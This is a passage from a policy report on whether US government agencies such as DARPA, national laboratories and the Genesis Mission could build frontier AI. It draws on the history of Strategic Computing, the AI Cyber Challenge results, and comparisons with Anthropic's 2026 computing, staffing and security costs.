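Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, wanted a single contractor to assemble the software from different laboratories and install it in the three military products. He left before he finished working out this plan. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in September 1985, sorted the projects into new categories and broke some of the links Ohlander's plan relied on. Amarel also spent much of his two years fighting for money. A deficit-reduction law forced spending cuts in 1986 and 1987, and Reagan protected his missile defense program, so the cuts fell more heavily on programs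 like Strategic Computing.

Jack Schwartz, Amarel's successor, did not believe anyone could coordinate the development of such a complex technology. He backed whatever was advancing fastest and withdrew support from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. This was a reasonable way to choose research, but the military products depended on expert systems.

Stephen Squires, who stayed from beginning to end, had the most successful method. He gave new ideas small sums and increased a project's funding as it showed that it could work on a larger scale. He mostly applied this method to computers, though, and had less success with the software meant to run on them.

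DARPA had seven directors during Strategic Computing, one of them acting. Former managers praise turnover for bringing in new ideas, and it may do little harm when projects are separate. But Strategic Computing's parts were meant to work together, so a newcomer who changed one could leave another with nothing to connect to.

### What each part delivered

| Part | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | Better equipment for university researchers | A chip-making service, MOSIS, that outlasted the program |
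| Computers | Much faster machines | Working parallel computers, hard to program for most uses |
| Expert systems | A general system adaptable to many jobs | Useful specialized systems but no general one |
| Vision | Software that understands what a camera sees | Far short of the goal |
| Speech and language | Software that understands spoken and written English | Goals met or exceeded |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A self-driving Army vehicle | Ended early; related research continued at Carnegie Mellon University |
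| Pilot's Associate | An assistant for fighter pilots | Ended early, with some useful components |
| Battle Management | Planning software for the Navy | Two working expert systems |

The best products did one well-defined job. DART, a program DARPA added later, planned the loading of military supplies. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing. They give no calculation, so the claim is better evidence that the military liked DART than of the return on DARPA's spending.

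Squires's main achievement was to make massively parallel computers practical. These machines split a problem among many processors, and many experts had doubted they had a future. DARPA paid companies to develop the machines and bought them for its researchers. By 1993 two of those companies, Thinking Machines and Intel, held about two-thirds of the commercial market, and competitors complained of favoritism. GAO found that DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the software was still primitive. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

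MOSIS was less glamorous but more successful. It put chip designs from many researchers on a single silicon wafer, so a university could have a few chips made without paying for a whole production run. DARPA normally expects others to take over its successful projects, but MOSIS could not survive commercially, so the agency kept paying for it. It was the closest Strategic Computing came to a permanent facility, though a university institute ran it rather than DARPA.

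### Why DARPA gave up on machine intelligence

By the late 1980s the computers were improving much faster than the AI software. Most AI programs reasoned one step after another, so they gained little from a machine that did thousands of things at once. Many problems in science and engineering, such as modeling the weather, were easy to divide among processors. Squires stopped trying to fit his machines to the AI software and pursued speed for its own sake, aiming for a trillion operations per second by 1996.

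In 1991 DARPA split its computing office into separate hardware and software offices. The hardware work became part of a government-wide high-performance computing program, for which the White House requested $638 million in fiscal year 1992. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, and Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed." Congress never demanded a full review of what the program's billion dollars had bought.

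Roland and Shiman blame the failure on the parts never connecting, but they doubt that any manager could have connected them. Apollo's engineers could plan how the spacecraft's components would fit together because those components existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing had a schedule for combining components nobody had invented yet. Gwern similarly suggests in *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of the book, that many of the program's goals were premature.

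That is the most convincing explanation. One modern AI chip performs about a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, roughly 100,000 times the program's target, and companies use many thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Better management in 1985 might have produced a better robotic vehicle but could not have made up that difference. Parallel hardware was still a good investment, because the computation in today's neural networks can be divided very well among processors.

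Strategic Computing's failure is therefore only weak evidence against a large government AI project today. Companies already have a working method for training frontier models, so such a project would be more like Apollo than Strategic Computing was. Turnover and budget cuts would still be a problem, since a long training effort also needs stable staffing and funding.

### CALO and Siri

In 2003, DARPA tried again to combine many kinds of AI, this time for a more modest product. The Personalized Assistant that Learns program (PAL), one of the cases in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, aimed to build software that could manage an office worker's email, meetings and tasks and improve by watching that person work. The first awards were $22 million to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, for a system called CALO, and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon for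 a smaller one called RADAR. The usual estimate for the whole program is $150 million over five years. CALO involved about 300 researchers at about 25 universities and companies.

SRI assembled their work into one system, much as Ohlander had wanted a single contractor to do in the 1980s. Each year testers examined the whole system, comparing a version of CALO that had learned from its users with one that had not, to measure how much the learning helped. Carnegie Mellon's testers asked volunteers to reorganize a conference that had suddenly lost rooms, with and without RADAR's learning. The shared annual test gave the research teams a strong reason to make their parts work together, and a better office assistant was useful even if one part worked less well than hoped.

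SRI created a company called Siri in 2007 to sell a consumer assistant. Apple bought it in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the next year. Siri drew on people and ideas from CALO but was much narrower, taking spoken requests and passing them to services such as restaurant booking. Some PAL technology also went into an Army command system. This was an excellent result by DARPA's standards, but Apple, not the government, decided what Siri would become.

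### AI Next

By 2018 neural networks had transformed AI, and companies were leading the field. That September DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The total covered both new and existing programs, so it is not directly comparable to Strategic Computing's $1 billion, which was extra money for a single plan.

DARPA divided the history of AI into waves. The first used rules written by people, as in expert systems, and the second used statistical learning from large amounts of data. AI Next was meant to start a third, with machines that could explain their decisions and adapt to unfamiliar situations. One program worked on explanations that users could understand, and another on defenses against images altered to fool a neural network. To test new ideas quickly, DARPA offered awards of up to $1 million for work that would start within about three months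 and last up to 18 months.

These were real weaknesses, and companies had less commercial reason to fix some of them. But DARPA's diagnosis was partly wrong. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, soon became much better at answering common-sense questions and learning new tasks from a few examples. Companies achieved much of the adaptability DARPA wanted by scaling up the second wave's statistical methods.

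### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA launched a two-year competition, with help from ARPA-H, to build systems that automatically find and repair security flaws in open-source software. Hospitals, banks and utilities rely on this software, and volunteers maintain much of it. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real programs. A system earned points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and repairing it, with credit for speed and accuracy. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that competed, notes that the rules prohibited human help during the contest.

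DARPA (2024) set the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small businesses got $1 million each to take part, the seven semifinal winners got $2 million each, and the top three finalists shared $8.5 million. The payments before the final let small companies and universities spend a year improving their systems.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
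| Planted flaws found | 22 (37 percent) | 54 of 63 (86 percent) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25 percent) | 43 of 63 (68 percent) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, so early news reports give lower success rates. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize, and Trail of Bits came second. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair and spent about $152 per successful task. The two rounds used different tests, so the jump in scores doesn't measure the systems' improvement exactly, but finding 18 previously unknown flaws in real software is a useful result.

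The contestants relied heavily on language models whose development DARPA had not funded. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost of the final round at $359,000, of which $82,000 paid for 1.9 million requests to language models and the rest for ordinary computing. Andrew Carney, the program manager, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had combined the models with older methods of analyzing programs in "truly novel" ways.

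Teams had to release their systems as open-source software, but the release does not include the companies' models. If a company raised its price or withdrew a model, users would have to switch to another one and check that the system still worked. The companies also kept improving their models for this kind of work. In 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin urged the Pentagon to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for security gaps, Defense Daily reported.

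### DARPA's AI research in 2026

In May 2026 DARPA renamed its main computing office the Information Processing Techniques Office, the name it had under Kahn (DARPA 2026). Its current research is quite different from his. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call for proposals issued in June, asks for AI that uses far less energy and that soldiers can understand and trust, and for ways to reduce the risk that a machine's actions conflict with human interests. The office's other two priorities are secure computing and the resilience of complex systems such as power grids.

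The call excludes research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements," which seems to rule out training a larger version of an existing model. It also requires that a project's cost fit the office's resources. Other programs test or adapt AI for military use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) sought teams to probe battlefield AI for weaknesses. In July, DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests over Florida.

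None of these programs trains a general-purpose model near the frontier. How much DARPA spends on AI altogether is hard to say. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) has three DARPA lines for advanced technology:

- $1.568 billion for "DARPA Advanced Technology Development";
- $540 million for "Advanced Complex Systems";
- $331 million for "Advanced Enabling Technologies."

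Together they make up nearly half of DARPA's request, and none is specifically for AI. They replaced six narrower lines in fiscal year 2026, which made the spending harder to track. In 2024 Matt Turek, a senior official in the computing office, said that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. But a drone program that uses a small neural network for navigation would count toward that share, so the figure is a poor measure of spending on AI research itself.

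The Pentagon has asked for more AI computing of its own, though not through DARPA. Defence Blog, a military news site, describes a new $4.2 billion item in the 2027 budget request, almost as large as DARPA's entire 2026 budget. All of the money would have to come from a spending bill separate from the regular annual budget.

### Too little money, or a deliberate choice?

In the 1980s DARPA paid for much of the country's advanced AI research and helped create a market for the computers it wanted. In the Cyber Challenge, companies gave contestants access to models that DARPA had not helped train. The two common explanations for this change are each right about a different period.

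One explanation is that AI became too expensive for DARPA, which has to divide its budget among aircraft, biology, electronics and much else, while a frontier company can put most of its money into a few models. This is clearly true now, but it was less true when DARPA announced AI Next, a $2 billion campaign. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was half that amount. Outside estimates put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at roughly $5 million to $12 million, which a single DARPA program could have paid.

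The other explanation is that DARPA chose to work on problems companies were neglecting. That is a sensible use of public money, since a second-rate copy of a commercial model would have added little. AI Next's programs and the 2026 call both fit this explanation well. But while DARPA could have afforded to work on the same problems as companies in 2018, it could not today, so its preference for neglected problems is no longer much evidence of what it would do with a larger budget.

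Paying for one GPT-3 would not have kept DARPA at the frontier, because OpenAI went on to build larger models with many of the same people, and each cost far more than the last. A DARPA program usually has a budget for four to six years and a manager who may leave before it ends. To keep up, the agency would have had to hold a team together and multiply its budget every few years, before knowing whether the next model would be worth the cost.

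## What frontier AI development needs, compared with what these agencies have

A single DARPA program could have paid for the computing that trained GPT-3 in 2020. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, about twice DARPA's budget for the whole year. Anthropic's accounts are the best public guide to what frontier AI development costs, because it had to publish them before listing its shares in November. Google also spends heavily on AI, but its parent company's accounts combine that spending with the costs of a much larger business.

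### Computing

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. A government laboratory with few users could avoid much of the cost of serving customers. It would still have to pay for training runs and for the many experiments, often unsuccessful, that researchers use to decide what to train.

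The cost of frontier AI development is growing quickly. At the end of September, Anthropic had committed to pay $70.7 billion over the next 12 months, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of its $900.9 billion in commitments falls due before the end of 2030.

A smaller example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. By late 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 AI chips, or accelerators, in one cluster in Memphis. At $2.50 an hour each, renting that many for a year costs:

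100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $2.2 billion

That excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. Anthropic now rents on a much larger scale. Its deal with Google covers up to a million of Google's own chips, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. At $2.50 an hour each, a million chips would cost $22 billion a year, though Google's price isn't public and the chips need not all be in one cluster. SpaceX has disclosed that it charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. That is $15 billion a year, almost seven times the cost of the 100,000-chip example.

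The table sets both the small example and Anthropic's commitments against whole agency budgets.

| Budget | Amount | Cost of 100,000 rented accelerators, as a share of the budget | Days of Anthropic's commitments it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, fiscal 2026 | $4.322 billion | 51 percent | 22 |
| Defense Innovation Unit | About $1 billion | About 220 percent | 5 |
| ARPA-H, requested for fiscal 2027 | $945 million | 232 percent | 5 |
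| ARPA-E, fiscal 2026 | $350 million | 626 percent | 2 |
| All defense-wide research, fiscal 2026 | $35.0 billion | 6 percent | 181 |

DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and ARPA-E together could cover Anthropic's commitments for 29 days if they stopped all their other work. IARPA's budget is secret, but even $1 billion would add only five days. The defense-wide research account, which pays for DARPA, missile defense research and much else, would run out in six months. The figure for that account comes from OMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, which records how the White House budget office released the money.

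This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Anthropic will use some of its computing to serve customers. Subtracting a third leaves about $47 billion, which is still eight times the three agencies' combined budgets.

### Power and long contracts

Google's deal comes with more than a gigawatt of power, or roughly a kilowatt per chip if Google supplies the full million. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips would need about 100 megawatts. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX cover more than ten gigawatts of new capacity, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a single training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

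Nobody can build this much capacity within one budget year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that some of its power agreements last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. Data center owners borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven large contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value.

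A federal agency cannot easily make such a promise. The Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from committing money before Congress provides it. Congress has made exceptions, such as letting the military sign energy contracts of up to 30 years for its bases, but DARPA has no general power to lease computers for a decade on the expectation of future budgets.

### Staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The total includes sales, legal and other staff as well as researchers and engineers. The company grew by an average of more than 200 people a month, which means it added as many people every three weeks as DARPA has special posts. It spent $3.2 billion on personnel in half a year, nearly three-quarters of DARPA's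 annual budget.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, an AI infrastructure engineer, argues that hiring and keeping staff is the biggest obstacle to government-built AI. He was responding in 2024 to a proposal that the government build its own chips, data centers and models. The proposal assumed that the government could find affordable specialists who cared about the mission. Lockwood calls this absurd for AI and says experts will keep leaving for companies until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that he overstates how hard it is to staff an organization of about a hundred people, but nobody has tested his claim on one with thousands.

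### Half the staff gone in two years

Suppose a government laboratory has 2,000 researchers and engineers on four-year terms, with their start dates spread evenly. Each year 500 leave, so half of the original staff are gone after two years, and the laboratory has to hire almost ten people a week to stay the same size. Jackel needed six months to learn the fields of the two DARPA programs he took over. If newcomers to the laboratory need as long, 250 people are still learning at any time.

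Turnover hurts small teams more. If five engineers with independent start dates keep a training system running, the chance that all five are still there after one year is 0.75⁵, or 24 percent. After two years it is 0.5⁵, or 3 percent. Extending every appointment to DARPA's legal maximum of six years would help, but a third of the staff would still leave within two years.

These departures matter because each model builds on the last one. Engineers have to know why an earlier run failed, which data they threw out, and which odd-looking code prevents a crash. A laboratory that trains one model after another has no convenient time for everyone to leave.

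Anthropic's growth complicates this argument. In September 2026, at least 82 percent of its staff had been there for less than 21 months, so a frontier developer can evidently work with mostly new people. But Anthropic's veterans can stay and teach new staff, whereas fixed terms would force the most experienced people out. A government laboratory could perhaps rotate its program managers and keep a core of permanent engineers, though permanent federal jobs usually pay even less than DARPA's special posts.

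The pace of the field adds to the difficulty. In 2024, Belfield expected the few companies capable of frontier training runs to attempt them only once or twice a year, with each run taking months. DARPA takes six to eight months to go from writing a public call to signing contracts, so a model generation could pass before the teams it funds began work. An engineer on a four-year term might see four to eight generations at that pace, but would have to leave soon after becoming very good at the job.

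### Keeping the model safe

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model without paying to train it. RAND, a research organization, defines five levels of security for weights. A developer at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the top two levels are meant to stop attacks by states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached level three. That assessment is more than two years old, so companies may have improved their security since.

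The government's security advantages include guarded buildings, isolated networks and a system for investigating staff before they see secrets. But its record is uneven. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

DARPA's usual way of working would waste much of the government's advantage, because its performers do the research on their own premises. If five performers each held a copy of the weights, and each copy had an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10 percent.

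### Revenue and users

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Tully notes that in the second quarter the company took in about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing. That ratio may not last. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments.

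A government laboratory could operate without making a profit, but Congress would have to fund its full cost every year. If the laboratory sold access to its model, federal law would generally require it to hand the receipts to the Treasury unless Congress made an exception.

Paying customers also tell a developer when a model is bad. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew by 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to three versions of its Opus model that users disliked, and to a strong new model from OpenAI. The slowdown may have other causes, such as a seasonal dip, but a company with paying customers learns within months that something is wrong. Federal employees could also test a government model, but they would be less useful critics if their agencies had told them to use it and they could not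 switch to a competitor.

### What would close each gap

In the table, "money" means a larger budget would be enough. "New law" means Congress would have to lift a legal limit or make an exception to it. "Design" means the body would have to give up part of how it works.

| Requirement | Research funders (DARPA, IARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H) | Defense Innovation Unit | In-Q-Tel | In-house teams (US Digital Service, Tech Force) |
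|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of computing | Money | Money | Money | Money |
| Leases and power contracts lasting many years | New law | New law | Money | New law |
| Thousands of specialists | New law and design | New law and design | Money and design | New law |
| Experienced staff who can stay | New law and design | New law | No gap | Design |
| One team building one model | Design | Design | Design | No gap |
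| Control of the weights | Design | Design | Design | Money |
| Revenue and users | New law | New law | Design | New law |

The gaps in the research funders' design are hard to close because they come from features that other governments admire. One such feature is competition among teams, which works well when a small sum is enough to test an idea. But if five teams split 100,000 accelerators evenly, each gets 20,000, and none can train as large a model as a competitor that uses all 100,000 together. DARPA could give everything to one team, but its managers would then lose the comparison they use to decide which teams to stop funding.

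In-Q-Tel has fewer legal gaps because it is private, but it invests by buying small stakes and would have to become a different organization to run a laboratory.

### The case for a larger agency

Supporters of a government laboratory can fairly argue that Congress could spend more than today's budgets suggest. The Defense Department received $1.01 trillion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year equal 7 percent of that, so the country could afford a frontier laboratory if it made one a high enough priority.

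Congress has also multiplied budgets before. It raised the Defense Innovation Unit's budget from $43 million to $112 million in a single year, according to AIP's *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*. The unit now gets about $1 billion. A 2025 law gave the Defense Department $156.2 billion on top of its regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement*. That is more than twice Anthropic's bill for the coming year.

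A laboratory needs the money every year, though, and these agencies have a weaker record of steady funding. The budget line that helps the Defense Innovation Unit get technology to troops received $572 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025, and the request for 2026 was $281 million, according to HigherGov's *Defense Innovation Unit Fielding*. Some of the money may have come through other lines, but no one could plan a ten-year lease around those figures. Lackey's *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request relies on a separate spending bill for $350 billion, which leading Republicans on the appropriations committees have dismissed. The Pentagon's $4.2 billion item for AI computing would also have to come from outside the regular budget.

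Lackey adds that the White House issued two ambitious AI directives in June, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request that set aside no money for the AI software the directives require. He works for a company that sells such software, so he has an interest in the complaint, but the request does omit that money. Congress would have to multiply DARPA's budget by 16 to match Anthropic's commitments, and even the administration's most ambitious AI plans fall far short of that.

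#### Renting the computers

Anthropic's experience is strong evidence that a laboratory can rent its computers. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its computing bill. A government laboratory could start without building a data center first.

Renting computing at short notice is expensive, however. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, more than DARPA's annual budget. The company reported that this computing cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Rijo lists this as a main reason for Anthropic's $567 million operating loss that quarter, along with a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

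Short-term capacity can also disappear. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month under their two agreements once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. DARPA's entire annual budget would cover six weeks at that price. Longer contracts are safer and cheaper per chip, but agencies have trouble signing them. Anthropic is moving partly away from renting. It plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Tully says it will buy the chips for some of them.

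#### Using the exemptions that exist

The agencies are small, but their legal exemptions are broad. Other transaction agreements have no maximum value, and the defense secretary has 2,500 posts for outside experts, which would be enough to staff a substantial laboratory.

The Defense Innovation Unit can now also award prizes directly. West (2026), the unit's director, told Congress about a $100 million competition to coordinate autonomous systems, the largest prize the department had ever offered. Anthropic's spending commitments for the coming year average about $100 million every twelve hours.

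Most of these powers make it easier for an agency to pay others to do the work. Only the hiring powers help much if the agency wants to run the laboratory itself, and they do not let it sign long leases, keep the money it takes in, or pay researchers what a company would.

#### Letting AI do the research

One argument for a government laboratory is that it may soon need far fewer people. If AI systems can do most of the research, pay caps and short terms matter less, because caps on salaries don't limit what an agency may spend on software. A laboratory that needed 200 specialists instead of 2,000 would fit within the 327 special posts the Defense Department already has.

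Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Mowshowitz reads automated research as its core business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to competitors if it fails to achieve this. Companies selling shares often make exciting promises, but they can be sued for misleading investors, so the statement deserves more weight than a press release.

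Automation would still leave most of the cost. Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on computing and staff in the first half of 2026, and staff accounted for 26 percent of that. If automation had cut staff costs by 90 percent without raising computing costs, the total would have been $9.3 billion, or $18.5 billion at an annual rate, which is more than four times DARPA's budget. Computing costs would probably rise, since automated researchers run on the same scarce chips as the models they develop. So far Anthropic has expanded its staff and computing together, though much of the hiring may reflect its growing business rather than its research.

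A government laboratory would also have to buy or build the automated researchers. The companies that build them would be its competitors, and might refuse to sell it their best systems or sell them only after a delay. The laboratory could train its own, but then it would need the large human staff that automation was supposed to replace.

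## National laboratories and partnerships as possible hosts

A government laboratory that trained frontier models would need thousands of specialists who could stay for years. The Energy Department already has laboratories that large, and almost none of their staff are federal employees.

### How a contractor-run laboratory works

The department has 17 national laboratories, and outside organizations run 16 of them. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the government owns the land, the buildings and the supercomputers, and the department sets the mission. A partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a research nonprofit, hires the staff and manages the work. The department pays the partnership's costs plus a fee.

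Because the contractor is the employer, civil-service rules on hiring and pay don't apply, and nobody has to leave after four or six years. The criminal law on federal employees' financial conflicts doesn't apply either, although the contracts have their own conflict-of-interest rules. The staff usually stay when a new contractor takes over. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 2006. Two consortia have run it since, and most of the staff kept their jobs both times.

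In 2025 the government generally reimbursed contractors for up to $671,000 of each employee's pay, about 50% more than DARPA can pay, though the law allows exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. Laboratories pay most researchers much less than this limit. Even someone paid the full $671,000 would earn less than half of what OpenAI reportedly gave its average employee in stock that year.

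The contractor also has to follow the department's orders on safety, security, construction and much else. Large construction projects have to pass a series of approvals called critical decisions. One such project is the Electron-Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. According to the *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026), the department approved a second round of early purchases for it in January 2026 and expects to finish it in late 2035. An AI computer that took that long to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

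The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* supports this kind of laboratory but acknowledges that the department's closer oversight has led to complaints of lost flexibility and micromanagement. A commission that Congress set up made a similar criticism in 2015 and urged the department to tell its laboratories what to achieve and let them decide how.

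Security rules can also disrupt research. In 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work after two classified disks appeared to be missing. Some of the work did not resume for months, and investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Belfield writes that to protect against foreign spies, AI researchers would have to work in small, windowless rooms without personal devices, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and get permission to attend conferences abroad. He expects this to make recruiting harder and research slower. Many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign citizens, who can rarely get a clearance.

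Contractor-run laboratories are free of civil-service rules, which makes it easier to hire and dismiss people, but they depend on yearly funding as much as any agency does. The federation cites NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, as a model because it has landed several rovers on Mars. But in February 2024 the laboratory laid off about 530 people, 8 percent of its staff, while Congress was still arguing over money for a mission to bring back Martian rocks.

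### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It is the largest American effort to use AI in the national laboratories, and its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads it.

By its first anniversary, Genesis had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). A call for proposals in March offered $293 million and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. One of the chosen projects, led by Idaho National Laboratory, has 32 partners and applies AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. Another, led by Brookhaven, aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day.

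Genesis also has new computers. The department announced Lux, at Oak Ridge, in October 2025, and it started running less than a year later. Under the plan, the chipmaker AMD and its partners supply the equipment and capital, the department houses the machine, and both sides use it. Lux is good evidence that a national laboratory can get a computer quickly when a company wants to provide one. The department has also announced Solstice, a much larger machine for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, as many as xAI had in its Memphis cluster in late 2024.

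#### Whose models Genesis uses

The AI models Genesis trains are mostly specialized. The executive order describes a platform to "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents," according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026). A scientific foundation model learns from data such as genomes, weather records or measurements of materials, and researchers adapt it to particular problems. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department awarded $320 million for AI in science in December 2025, most of it to the laboratories. The awards included $30 million for a group led by Argonne that develops scientific foundation models.

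The general-purpose models come from companies. In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total has since reached $2.5 billion. These pledges are worth less than cash because the companies decide what a credit costs and what it buys. The pledges also introduce thousands of scientists to the companies' products.

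The projects are far too small to train a frontier model. The smaller awards are $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $750,000 would rent about 45 AI chips for that time, leaving nothing for salaries. Solstice would be large enough for serious training if one team had all of it for months, but the laboratories normally divide their machines among many research groups.

A laboratory can run a frontier model that it did not train. In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers for use by scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI was evidently willing to put some of its most valuable property on a government-controlled computer. Having the models did not give Los Alamos the staff or the methods to build the next version.

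#### The fight over money

Gil says Genesis is short of money. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work in three offices. The department is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11.

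Other scientists complain that Genesis already takes too much. A longtime observer of the Energy Department told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science." Most of the program's money comes out of the department's regular budget, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the science policy think tank IFP. The March call drew on funds Congress had already provided for the current and earlier years. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 13 percent, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

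*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has denied that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. According to Stephenson's figures for nuclear physics, the White House proposal would cut that program's research money by $62 million, or about 30 percent, while the House of Representatives would cut it by only about $10 million. Physicists can win some money back through Genesis, whose goals include better particle accelerators, but only for work that uses AI. The complaint about diverted funds therefore fairly describes what the White House wants but overstates what Congress is likely to accept.

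A frontier project would make this conflict much worse. The whole Office of Science gets around $8 billion a year, which would cover Anthropic's spending commitments for about six weeks.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Swiss public institutions have trained a general-purpose language model themselves. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, released the model, Apertus, in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The universities employed the researchers, and the center, which belongs to ETH Zurich, ran the training on its Alps supercomputer. The project therefore meets every part of the definition of hosting, but the model was never close to the frontier.

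The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a model at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Belfield gives a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4, so Apertus took about a third as much computing as a model released two and a half years earlier. Training Apertus used up to 4,096 of the more than 10,000 advanced chips in Alps, for roughly 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $15 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Argonne's $30 million award for scientific models would pay for two such runs.

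When it came out, Apertus did about as well on multilingual tests as open models companies had released the year before. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, and far behind the best commercial systems. But its developers had other aims, and they published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the data, covered more than a thousand languages, and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. A hospital or a government office can run Apertus on its own computers and inspect its training data and methods, which few commercial models allow.

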